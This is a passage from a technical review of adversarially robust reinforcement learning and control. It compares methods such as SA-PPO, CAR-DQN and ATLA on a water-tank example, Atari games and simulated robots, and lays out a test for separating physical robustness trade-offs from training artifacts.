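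### Penalising changes of action

Since a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues instead bounded the damage an attack can do. Let D be the largest difference that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any set of actions). The attack then lowers the value of every state by at most

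2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The bound is very loose. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R_max is about 19,800, but two values can never differ by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 1%.

It does suggest penalising the policy during training for changing its actions when its observation changes slightly. SA-PPO applies this idea to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. A PPO policy usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s). When the action is a single number with standard deviation σ, the penalty at each visited state is the largest value of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²) over all ŝ in B(s). SA-PPO adds this penalty to the ordinary objective with a weight that the designer chooses. Two later methods are similar.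 RADIAL-PPO derives its penalty from guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs, and WocaR-PPO adds an estimate of the worst-case return.

In the water tank, μ(x) = −kx, so if the gauge can be wrong by up to ε, the penalty is k²ε²/(2σ²). A policy can always reduce the penalty by reacting less to its gauge, and at k = 0 the penalty is zero.

### When the ordinary optimum is also the most robust

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start instead from the observation that when an attack slightly changes the picture in a video game, the policy may choose a wrong action, but the right action usually stays the same. Their consistency assumption is that every false state the adversary may show has the same optimal actions as the true one. The optimal actions in a state s are those that maximize Q*(s, a), the return from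 taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards.

Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one. Whatever the adversary shows it, this policy picks an action that is also optimal in the true state, so its attacked return equals its natural return. No policy's attacked return can exceed its own natural return, because the adversary can choose to do nothing, and no policy has a higher natural return than the optimal one.

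The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the work, replaces it with a restriction on the adversary, who may now show the policy only states with the same optimal actions as the true state. The theorem then holds for every plant, but real attacks and sensor faults need not satisfy the restriction.

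Li and colleagues argue that the difference is negligible because exceptions are rare. If Q* is continuous and a perturbation of size ε can change the optimal action at a state, that state lies within ε of a tie, a state where two actions are equally good. They estimate that these exceptions take up a volume of about εᵈ, where d is the number of state variables.

This estimate seems far too low for most control problems because it requires a finite number of ties. If one action is best in one region and another is best in the region next to it, the whole boundary between them consists of ties, and the volume of exceptions shrinks only in proportion to ε. For ten state variables and ε = 0.01, that volume is about 10⁻², whereas the estimate gives about 10⁻²⁰.

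Volume is also a poor measure of how often exceptions matter. For example, a controller that balances a pole by pushing either left or right switches direction near the upright position, where a good controller keeps the pole almost all the time.

But exceptions near ties do little harm, because the wrong action there is almost as good as the right one. If shifting the state by ε changes Q* by at most Lε, the ordinary optimal policy loses at most 2Lε per step from misreading the state, or 2Lε/(1 − γ) in total. This holds for any number of actions. Large unavoidable losses require Q* to change sharply between states that the adversary can make the policy confuse, as it does at the two doors or the edge of the bridge.

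### Testing the assumption on the tank

In the tank, the optimal command is u = −0.618x, so any shift in the reading changes the optimal action, and the consistency assumption fails at every level. Under the restriction in the 2025 paper, the adversary could not change the reading at all, so the theorem would establish only that an optimal controller is optimal without an attack, which is true by definition.

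Li and colleagues' theory assumes a finite set of actions. Their proof that exceptions are rare finds a safe distance for each alternative action and takes the smallest, which could be zero if there were infinitely many actions. They also test their method on simulated robots with continuous actions, but those tests are evidence about the training method, not the theorem.

Even so, the tank has no trade-off between natural and attacked performance. With the same random inflow and cost as before (the average of x² + u²), completing the square shows that any controller that keeps the level bounded has an average cost of

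1.618 + 2.618 × average of (u + 0.618x)².

If an attack shifts the gauge reading by n, with |n| ≤ ε, the ordinary optimal controller applies u = −0.618(x + n). This differs by −0.618n from the input it would apply with an accurate gauge, so the attack adds at most 2.618 × 0.382ε² = ε² to the cost.

No other controller can guarantee a lower attacked cost. As in the earlier comparison of two tanks, a controller cannot tell a gauge that always reads ε too high from one that always reads ε too low. Its average cost over the two cases is ε² plus its cost with an accurate gauge, which is at least 1.618. The gain of 0.618 therefore gives both the lowest natural cost and the lowest attacked cost. The extra ε² comes from the sensor-bias floor described earlier, and no change to the controller can reduce it.

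Penalising changes of action would raise both the natural cost and the attacked cost of this controller, because any weight on the penalty lowers the gain below 0.618. At k = 0.3, for example, the natural cost is 2.14 and the attacked cost is at least 2.14 + ε².

A real trade-off appears if the tank leaks. Suppose it loses half of any excess each minute, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + d(t). The optimal gain is 0.266, which gives a natural cost of 1.133 and an attacked cost of up to 1.133 + 0.150ε². A controller that ignores the gauge has a cost of 1.333 with or without an attack. Ignoring the gauge therefore gives the lower attacked cost if the gauge can be wrong by more than 1.15, which is about the normal spread of the level without control. In that case, a designer who has no better gauge and wants a controller that reacts only to the current reading has to choose between natural and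 attacked performance.

### Average error and maximum error

If the ordinary optimal policy is robust, at least in video games, trained policies must be fragile for some other reason. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to how training measures error. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns an estimate Q of Q* and takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary training reduces the average error, which can be tiny even if the estimate is badly wrong in a few places.

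The counterexample is a point on a line from −1 to 1 that can step left or right. Moving right earns a reward equal to the position s, and moving left earns −s, so the best action is right when s is positive and left when s is negative. The value estimate is perfect except for very narrow downward spikes, at regular intervals, in the value of the correct action. On a spike, the policy chooses the wrong direction.

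Suppose the perturbation limit is ε = 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99, and there are 200 spikes on each side of zero. If each spike is 200 high and 0.0000025 wide, the average error is small, with an integral over the line of 0.1 for each action. The policy is wrong in only 0.05% of states. But every state is within 0.005 of a spike, so an adversary can make the policy choose the wrong direction in any state.

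By contrast, if the largest error is 0.1, the estimate can rank the two actions wrongly only when s is within 0.1 of zero. An adversary can then cause mistakes in at most 11% of states. We cannot measure this error directly during training because Q* is unknown, but we can measure the Bellman error, the mismatch between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. The largest error in Q is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error, but a small average Bellman error does not guarantee that the largest error in Q is small.

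The counterexample shows that an estimate can be fragile even when its average error is small, but not that training tends to produce such estimates. Li and colleagues leave for future work the question of how networks become vulnerable.

Their own method, CAR-DQN, approximates the maximum in two ways. For each recorded step, it finds the perturbed observation with the largest Bellman error. It then gives more weight to the steps in the batch where this error is largest. When the parameter λ is 0, only the worst step counts, and as λ grows the weights become equal. CAR-PPO applies the same idea to PPO.

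The results for the game RoadRunner help separate the two.

| Training on RoadRunner | Natural return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| Average Bellman error, no perturbations | 43,795 | 0 |
| Worst perturbation, all steps weighted equally | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Worst perturbation, worse steps weighted more (λ = 1) | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Worst perturbation, only the worst step counted (λ = 0) | 25,160 | 24,540 |

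Most of the robustness comes from training on perturbed observations. Weighting the worse steps more heavily improves both returns further, but using only the maximum error, the objective closest to the theory, gives the lowest natural return of the four. The paper compares ordinary training with λ = 1 to confirm that maximum error matters, but the two differ in both the weighting and the use of perturbed observations.

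### Results on video games

Atari games suit the consistency assumption because they have only a few actions and the usual perturbation is too small for a person to notice. It changes each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The table gives natural return, then return under an attack that follows the network's gradient for ten steps to search for a harmful perturbation.

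| Game | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 1,350 / 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 43,686 / 45,636 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

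The robust agents' two returns are nearly equal, as the theorem predicts for an optimal policy when the assumption holds. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, CAR-DQN has higher returns than the standard agent on both measures, so the standard agent was not on the trade-off frontier. Some of the gain in natural return may come from longer training, because the robust agents started from a standard agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

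SA-DQN's 11% loss of natural return on Freeway was an artifact of its training rather than a necessary trade-off for robustness. A second version of CAR-DQN scored 34.0 without an attack and 33.7 with one, so the loss was avoidable, at least against this attack. This version finds harmful perturbations during training by gradient search instead of computing bounds on the network's outputs. Such bounds could not certify any of this agent's actions as safe, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

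Natural return falls when training has to cover larger perturbations. When Li and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 1/255 to 5/255 on RoadRunner, CAR-DQN's natural return dropped by 14%, from 49,398 to 42,545, and RADIAL-DQN's dropped by 24%, from 46,224 to 35,160. CAR-DQN's smaller drop suggests that at least part of RADIAL-DQN's loss was avoidable. Some of the remaining loss could be due to a physical limit, if larger perturbations make it harder to tell apart situations that need different actions. It could also have occurred because the training problem became harder while the number of training steps stayed the same.

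### Results on simulated robots

The robots in the next table run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. The number after each robot's name is the largest permitted change to each observation, after scaling. Each entry gives the natural return, then the lowest return across six attacks. An arrow marks a policy that beat standard PPO on both returns. The figures come from a comparison by Li and colleagues, who trained two versions of CAR-PPO with different search methods, SGLD and PGD.

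| Method | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,622 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 ↑ | 4,875 / 997 ↑ | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 ↑ | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 ↑ | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
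| CAR-PPO (SGLD) | 3,566 / 1,990 ↑ | 4,622 / 3,134 | 4,599 / 3,888 | 5,056 / 3,088 |
| CAR-PPO (PGD) | 3,711 / 1,652 ↑ | 4,755 / 4,303 ↑ | 5,053 / 4,860 ↑ | 5,029 / 3,099 |

On Hopper, every robust method raised both natural and attacked return. On HalfCheetah, the first three robust methods each lost 5 to 6% of natural return, but CAR-PPO with PGD matched standard PPO's natural return and had more than twice the attacked return of any of the three. Judging by these six attacks, the earlier policies were therefore not on the trade-off frontier.

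Ant is the exception, because no robust method beat standard PPO's natural return there. SA-PPO nearly matched it, and CAR-PPO with PGD fell 6.5% short of it but had the highest attacked return. The results don't rule out a policy that does better on both natural and attacked return, but no method in this comparison produced one.

Zhang and colleagues had already seen robust training raise natural return. On a humanoid robot with 376 observed quantities, SA-PPO increased natural return from 5,271 to 6,624 and return under attack from 884 to 6,074. They suggest that a robust objective can help ordinary learning on tasks that are hard to train. On Walker2d, the effect on natural return depended on how the algorithm handled the penalty. Standard PPO scored 4,620, while SA-PPO scored 4,912 when it searched for the worst perturbation by gradient and 4,487 when it computed an upper bound on the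 penalty.

Results with DDPG, another learning algorithm, were similarly mixed. The robust version more than doubled return under attack on Ant and also raised natural return there, but natural return fell slightly on Hopper and on a robot arm that reaches for targets. On a task with a pole on a cart, the standard policy scored 1,000 without an attack and 92 with one, while one robust version scored 1,000 in both cases, so it gained robustness with no loss of natural return.

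### Training against attacks of the wrong strength

Zhang and colleagues found that attacking a policy during training, the most obvious way to make it robust, could ruin both its natural performance and its performance under attack. Attacking a PPO policy for Hopper at half of its training steps reduced its natural return from 3,168 to 174, and attacking it at every step reduced the return to 6. These losses came from the training method, since SA-PPO reached a natural return of over 3,500 on the same robot.

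Zhang and colleagues (2021) got better results by training the adversary as well. Their method, ATLA, alternates between training the policy and training the adversary. While the policy is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to attack it. The adversary acts by giving the policy false observations, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. ATLA beat penalty-based methods on some of the four robots they tested, and combining it with a penalty gave the best results at the time.

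Schott and colleagues address the strength of the attacks directly. An attack that is too strong leaves the policy with no reward to learn from, and one that is too weak teaches it nothing. They therefore adjust the strength at each state. With Q_normal as the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst as the best achievable under the strongest attack, they permit only attacks under which some policy could still achieve

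Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst).

A neural network estimates the return still achievable at each attack strength. According to the paper, intermediate values of α produced policies that withstood a wide range of perturbations while keeping their natural performance. These policies did better than those trained with attacks of a fixed or randomly chosen strength.

The parameter α also makes the trade-off between worst-case and natural return explicit. Roughly, the policy switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in natural return. With α = 0.3, the worst-case gain must exceed about 0.43 points to justify losing one point of natural return. In a grid world where the attacks changed the agent's movements, standard worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal, while planning with α = 0.3 still reached the goal. Standard planning lost natural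 return because of the set of attacks it was designed to withstand.

### Weak attacks, few seeds and tuning

The return reported for a policy under attack depends heavily on which attacks were used. On Hopper, standard PPO scored 2,923 under random noise, 1,763 under an attack that maximises the change in the policy's action, and 79 under a learned adversary. Testing with random noise alone would have made standard PPO look robust.

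Policies trained to be robust can still lose much of their return under some attacks. SA-PPO on Walker2d kept a return of at least 2,775 under five of the six attacks, but the sixth reduced it to 997. In that attack, a trained adversary picks a harmful direction in which to push the policy's action, and a gradient step finds the perturbation that does so. CAR-PPO's high returns under attack could fall in the same way. Li and colleagues mention a newer attack that links its perturbations over time and weakens robust agents further, but they do not include it in their comparison.

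Results also depend heavily on chance, because two training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies. To allow for this, Li and colleagues trained 17 agents for each setting and reported a median one. But they chose that agent using natural return and the four attacks that need less computation, then tested only that agent against the two learned adversaries. Those two attacks produced the lowest return in 19 of the 24 entries in the robot table, so most of the attacked returns there were each measured on a single agent. Zhang and colleagues have broader evidence for SA-PPO. They trained at least 15 agents per robot and attacked all of them, and the attacked returns were consistently higher than for standard PPO at the median and at both quartiles.

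Tuning matters as well. The next table shows what happened to CAR-PPO with PGD when only λ changed.

| λ | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,660 / 601 | 3,247 / 1,098 | 4,751 / 4,354 |
| 100 | 3,608 / 1,103 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 3,291 / 2,991 |
| 1,000 | 3,711 / 1,652 | 3,400 / 1,362 | 5,053 / 4,860 |

The main comparison uses the best setting for each robot. The returns on Walker2d and HalfCheetah do not rise or fall steadily with λ, so chance differences between agents may explain as much of the variation as λ does. If only λ = 1,000 had been tested, robustness would have appeared to reduce Walker2d's natural return by 26%.

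## How can one tell a physical limit from a training artifact?

On Walker2d, changing one training parameter removed most of an apparent cost of robustness, so that part of the cost was an artifact. Retraining alone can't show the opposite. If every setting gives poor results, the plant may be the cause, or all the settings may share a flaw. A more reliable test also uses what engineers can calculate about the plant. It has five steps:

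1. Compute the plant's lower bounds.
2. Compute the frontier, or come as close to it as possible, with model-based controllers that use the same sensors and actuators as the policy.
3. Measure the policy's own response at each frequency.
4. Retrain the policy in different ways on the same plant.
5. Change the plant and repeat the original training.

### A learned gain of 0.3

Suppose that training on the water tank produces the policy u = −0.3x, which has a nominal cost of 2.14 and a worst-case gain from inflow to level and command of 3.48. With the same gauge and pump, the controller u = −0.618x has a nominal cost of 1.62 and a worst-case gain of 1.90. It is better on both criteria, so the policy's shortfall is a training artifact. Comparing the policy with the minimum of each criterion, 1.618 for nominal cost and 1.41 for worst-case gain, would not be enough to show this, because no controller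 reaches both minimums at once.

Moving on from 0.618 to 1 is a real trade, because both of those gains are on the frontier.

Retraining should confirm this. If the training had penalised changes in action, as SA-PPO does, the penalty for this policy would be proportional to k², and a weight of 7.8 would produce a gain of 0.3.

| Weight on k² | Learned gain | Nominal cost | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
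| 7.8 | 0.30 | 2.14 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.68 | 2.27 |
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.90 |

Both criteria improve as the weight falls, which could not happen if the policy had started on the frontier.

Changing the plant gives a further check. Halving the pump's strength raises the extra nominal cost that full protection actually requires from 24% to 95% of the lowest nominal cost. Retraining the penalised policy on the weaker pump barely changes its excess over the lowest nominal cost, from 32% to 31%. The excess doesn't change with the plant's own trade-off, so the plant is probably not its source.

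These conclusions hold only for the two chosen criteria. A gain of 0.3 has a lower peak of |S| than 0.618 (1.18 against 1.45), and it stays stable with a pump 6.7 times as strong as expected, compared with 3.2 times. A designer who worries mainly about a badly calibrated pump might prefer the lower gain. Designers therefore have to fix the criteria before the test, or they can defend almost any policy afterwards.

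### The baseline

The lower bounds depend only on the plant's unstable poles and zeros, its delay and its available bandwidth, so an engineer can compute them before any training. The frontier takes more work to compute. On a linear plant, LQG design gives one end, H-infinity design gives the other, and the adversarial method of Lee and colleagues gives controllers in between.

Lee and colleagues also show how to evaluate any linear controller, including a linearised policy. If the closed loop is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bw(t) with output Cx(t) + Dw(t), where w is white noise of variance 1, then the state covariance Σ satisfies Σ = AΣAᵀ + BBᵀ, and the nominal cost is the trace of CΣCᵀ + DDᵀ. For the tank, Σ = (1 − k)²Σ + 1, so Σ is 1.96 when k = 0.3, and the cost is (1 + k²)Σ = 2.14. If a simulated policy's cost clearly differs from that of its linearisation, either the policy's nonlinearity matters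 or the model is wrong.

Nobody can compute the frontier for a walking robot in this way, so an engineer can only compare the policy with the best other controllers available. Finding one that does better on both criteria proves that the policy's shortfall is a training artifact, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of a physical limit.

The baseline also needs to be tuned about as thoroughly as the learned controllers. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) compares learned controllers with a PID controller, which reacts to the error, its integral and its rate of change. It tunes the PID controller by search, using about as many simulated episodes as each learned controller gets. It also trains each learning method 20 separate times, since results from only a few runs can be misleading.

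### Measuring S and T

If the network's weights are available, differentiating it gives its local gain. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) does this for the two networks of a learned flight controller and finds that higher local gains were associated with more accurate tracking. But S and T also depend on the plant. Measuring them on the running loop accounts for every delay and filter, including any that an engineer might forget to include in a calculation.

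One experiment gives both S and T. Add a small known signal n to the sensor reading, so that the policy receives y = z + n. Since z = S·d − T·n and S + T = 1, this makes

y = S·(d + n).

At the frequency of the added signal, y/n is therefore S and −z/n is T. For a sine wave, one can find these ratios by waiting for the transient to die out, multiplying each recording by a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, and averaging over a whole number of cycles.

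The ordinary disturbance d already makes the tank level vary by about 1 cm, so measuring a response of 0.1 cm to within 10% takes roughly 20,000 readings, or two weeks at one a minute. In a simulator, one can instead run the same random inflow twice, with and without the added signal, and subtract the results.

Broadband noise tests all frequencies in one run. S is then the cross-spectrum of y and n divided by the spectrum of n. The cross-spectrum measures how strongly the two signals vary together at each frequency. The added signal must come from outside the loop. Without an outside signal, the policy's command is always −C times its reading, so dividing the reading by the command gives −1/C, whatever the plant is.

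The same method can identify the plant. The LIGO mirrors are unstable without control, so Buchli and colleagues kept the linear controller running while they injected random noise into the actuator. They had to choose the noise level carefully, because driving the system even slightly too hard biases the measurement, and driving it much too hard pushes the interferometer out of resonance.

Bode's integral provides a check on the result. In a sampled loop with at least one step of delay, the average of ln|S| should equal the sum of ln|pᵢ| over the unstable poles of the plant and the policy. For the tank, the average should be zero. Measuring at widely spaced frequencies gives a small error, because |S| drops to zero at zero frequency and the measurement misses part of the dip. With k = 0.3, measuring at the midpoints of eight equal intervals gives an average of 0.043, and 100 intervals give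 0.0035. S + T = 1 can't be used as a check, because y = z + n by construction, even in a nonlinear loop.

An average well below the theoretical value usually means the experimenter stopped measuring at too low a frequency and missed some of the amplification. An average well above it can mean the policy has an unstable mode of its own, or the loop isn't behaving linearly.

Testing one frequency at a time can also mislead if the policy has memory. In the laboratory test by Landman and colleagues, the recurrent network reduced single-frequency vibrations at every frequency, probably because it identified each one and adapted to it. Plotted as |S|, these results would show no amplification anywhere, but the network was in effect a different controller at each frequency. Broadband noise, or a faint sine wave added to ordinary disturbances, gives the network less opportunity to adapt in this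 way.

### Why the answer depends on amplitude

Suppose another policy for the tank has a gain of 0.618, but its command levels off at 1 cm a minute. It matches the optimal controller for readings within 1.6 cm of the target. If the reading swings slowly by 4.1 cm each way, the policy clips the top and bottom of its command, and the part of the command at the swing's frequency is only 0.3 times the reading. An experimenter who tested only at that amplitude would report a gain of 0.3 and blame the training for the shortfall, even though the gain is still 0.618 for small disturbances.

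Engineers call this amplitude-dependent gain the describing function. It is an approximation because it ignores the other frequencies that clipping creates. If a sine wave input produces output at multiples of its frequency, the loop is not linear at that amplitude.

Very small signals also cause problems, because friction can hold a mechanism still and a digital sensor may not register the change. The experimenter should therefore repeat the measurement at several amplitudes, from about the level of the sensor noise up to the largest disturbance expected in use. Bode's integral applies to the small-amplitude measurements if the policy is smooth there.

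### Nonlinear Bode diagrams

Measurements at a few amplitudes can't rule out a higher gain at some other amplitude. Krebbekx, Tóth and Das (2026), in *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems*, compute an upper bound that covers all of them. At each frequency ω they define three gains, each the largest ratio of output size to input size over a class of signals:

- the sinusoidal gain, over sine waves of frequency ω
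- the harmonic gain, over signals made of ω and its multiples
- the subharmonic gain, over periodic signals with no content above ω.

For a linear loop, the sinusoidal gain is the ordinary frequency response.

The computation uses integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that limit what a nonlinear component can do. The example is a motorised disk with an off-centre weight, where gravity exerts a torque proportional to sin θ. The ratio sin θ/θ always lies between about −0.217 and 1, so

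(sin θ + 0.217θ)(θ − sin θ) ≥ 0.

The method replaces the sine with every component that satisfies this inequality, and a standard optimisation program finds a gain that none of them can exceed. The bound may be too high because it also covers components much worse than a sine. For a PID controller, the first bound did not reflect the integrator's removal of slow errors. Adding constraints that hold only for components that don't change over time corrected this.

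Krebbekx and colleagues checked the bounds with sine waves at eight frequencies and four amplitudes. In simulation, no gain exceeded its bound, and at each frequency the gain came very close to the bound for at least one amplitude. On the real disk, the gain at the smallest amplitude exceeded the bound at the four lowest frequencies. The likely reason is static friction, which the model omits and which kept the disk still most of the time.

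These diagrams could help with the test because they can certify an upper bound on the policy's worst-case gain, whereas trying disturbances in an experiment gives only a lower bound. If the certified bound were 1.5 for a policy on the tank, where the minimum is 1.41, retraining could lower the worst-case gain by at most 6%.

The demonstration used conventional controllers, with the nonlinearity in the plant. Junnarkar and colleagues describe a network's activation functions with constraints of the same kind, so a version for neural policies should be possible, though a large network would probably make the bounds looser. The diagrams also contain no phase, so they don't give phase margins. Finally, the loop must be stable for inputs of every size, which rules out any plant with a growing mode and a limited actuator, such as the stick, because a large enough push will always topple it.

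*State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) estimates stability margins from data by sweeping an input's frequency and recording the response.

### What each outcome means

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A controller with the same sensors and actuators beats the policy on both criteria | The gap between them is a training artifact |
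| Retraining improves both criteria | At least that much of the shortfall was an artifact |
| The policy is on the computed frontier | The trade-off is a physical limit for these criteria, and only different hardware or a different disturbance would relax it |
| Retraining improves one criterion and worsens the other, and the frontier is unknown | Undecided: the policies may lie along the frontier or well short of it |
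| The policy is far above the lower bound, but no better controller is known | Undecided: the bound may be out of reach, or the baselines may be weak |
| On an easier plant, the policy improves about as much as the frontier does | The plant probably accounts for most of the difficulty |
| On an easier plant, the frontier improves but the policy does not | Training is probably holding the policy back |
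| The policy appears to beat the frontier | The model, the attack or the information given to the baseline is probably wrong |

The last row has an exception. Nonlinear controllers can beat linear ones when the plant is uncertain, or when the disturbance is bounded at every step or isn't Gaussian, so the linear frontier isn't the true one in those cases.

Many policies will fall short for both reasons. The distance from the policy to the frontier is the training artifact, and the slope of the frontier is the physical trade-off.

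### How the test can mislead

An error in the plant model can reverse the conclusion about which gain is better. The case against the gain of 0.3 assumed an accurate gauge. If the gauge has random errors with a variance of 3.2, about three times the variance of the inflow, the nominal cost is 3.04 for a gain of 0.3 and 4.82 for 0.618. For such a gauge, 0.3 is almost exactly the best single gain, and even an LQG controller with a Kalman filter only lowers the cost to 2.98. A policy trained on the real tank would have learned the right gain, but an engineer whose model assumed an accurate gauge would have called it a mistake.

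A lower bound can also be impossible to reach. The tank's two minimums are a nominal cost of 1.618 and a worst-case gain of 1.41, but no controller achieves both. At a worst-case gain of 1.41, the nominal cost is 2.00, so measuring the shortfall from the two minimums would wrongly attribute 0.38 of unavoidable cost to training. The bounds for unstable poles and zeros can mislead in the same way, because each covers only one or two criteria.

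If the attack is too weak, a fragile policy looks robust. Under random inflows, the ratio of output to inflow is 1.46 for a gain of 0.3 and 1.41 for a gain of 1, so the two seem about equally robust. Under a constant inflow, the ratio for the gain of 0.3 rises to 3.48, while the ratio for the gain of 1 stays at 1.41.

The size of the perturbation matters as much as its shape. In the leaking tank, a policy that ignores the gauge has the lower cost under attack only if the reading can be wrong by more than 1.15 cm, so a test with 2 cm errors would favour that policy. If the real gauge is accurate to 0.1 cm, an attack adds a negligible amount to the optimal policy's cost, at most 0.0015.

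Finally, the policy may receive more information than the baseline does. If the simulator includes the coming inflow in the policy's observation, the policy could reach a nominal cost of 0.618, while no controller that learns of the inflow afterwards can get below 1.618. The LQG controller could do just as well with the same information, so the policy would only appear to break a physical limit. Less obvious examples of extra information include exact velocities that the real sensors don't measure and a longer history of readings.

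### Studies that have run parts of the test

No published study appears to have run all five steps on one neural policy. Several have run some of them.

| Plant | Lower bounds | Frontier | Frequency response | Training varied | Plant varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated stick and camera | Yes | One H-infinity design | No | No | Yes |
| LIGO mirrors | No | Approximate | Spectra of error and command | Two versions | No |
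| Magnetic levitation | No | No | One amplitude | Yes | No |
| Flexible rod on a cart | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratory pendulum | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The stick experiment by Xu and colleagues and the LIGO work, with its convex-optimised linear controllers, come closest to the full test. Together they cover most of it, but on different plants.

The magnetic levitation study, *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control*, has the most direct frequency measurement. The experimenters moved the commanded position or angle in a sine wave at 0.1 to 25.6 Hz and recorded how the levitating platform followed. They used a single amplitude of 0.5 mm or 0.5 degrees, about 80 times the noise in the position estimate, so the plots show the response to fairly large movements. The plots also may not equal T, because the network receives the command and the sensor readings as separate inputs and can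 treat them differently. They also loaded the platform with up to 325 g, and it stayed up. This tested how well a finished policy tolerates a changed plant, but learning what the plant allows would have required retraining with the load in place. On the unloaded platform, they trained with three strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network. Only one strength produced a controller that reliably followed new trajectories, so the failures of the other two were training artifacts.

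Junnarkar and colleagues tested different controllers on the same plant, a flexible rod on a cart, with a maximum possible reward of 4,000. Networks with no robustness requirement earned about 3,000. A network with a guaranteed disk margin earned about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500. The margin cannot explain the difference between the two controllers that share it, so at least about 750 points of the linear controller's shortfall came from its architecture or training.

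The paper describes the overall ordering as a typical trade-off between performance and robustness, but the drop from 3,000 to 2,250 could have other causes. The guarantee also covers model errors that change over time, which is more than an ordinary disk margin requires, and the method may reject some controllers that meet the guarantee. The constrained network was trained at half the learning rate. Measuring the unconstrained networks' margins would help, because if one already had the required margin, the drop would be an artifact.

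The pendulum study, *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, is clearer because only the simulator and some optimiser settings differed between the two policies. The policy from the simplified simulator lost control in three of five laboratory runs, even though nobody touched the pendulum, and the cart shook constantly in the other two. In simulations with the detailed model, that policy succeeded from 20% of the sampled starting states, compared with 57% for the policy trained on that model. The plant allowed better control, so the failure was a training artifact. The paper's analysis points to cart friction, which the simplified simulator left out.

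A quick check in simulation would probably have missed the problem. In a sample run on the detailed model, the weaker policy balanced the pendulum, and the main sign of trouble was that the cart moved slightly past its 20 cm limit.
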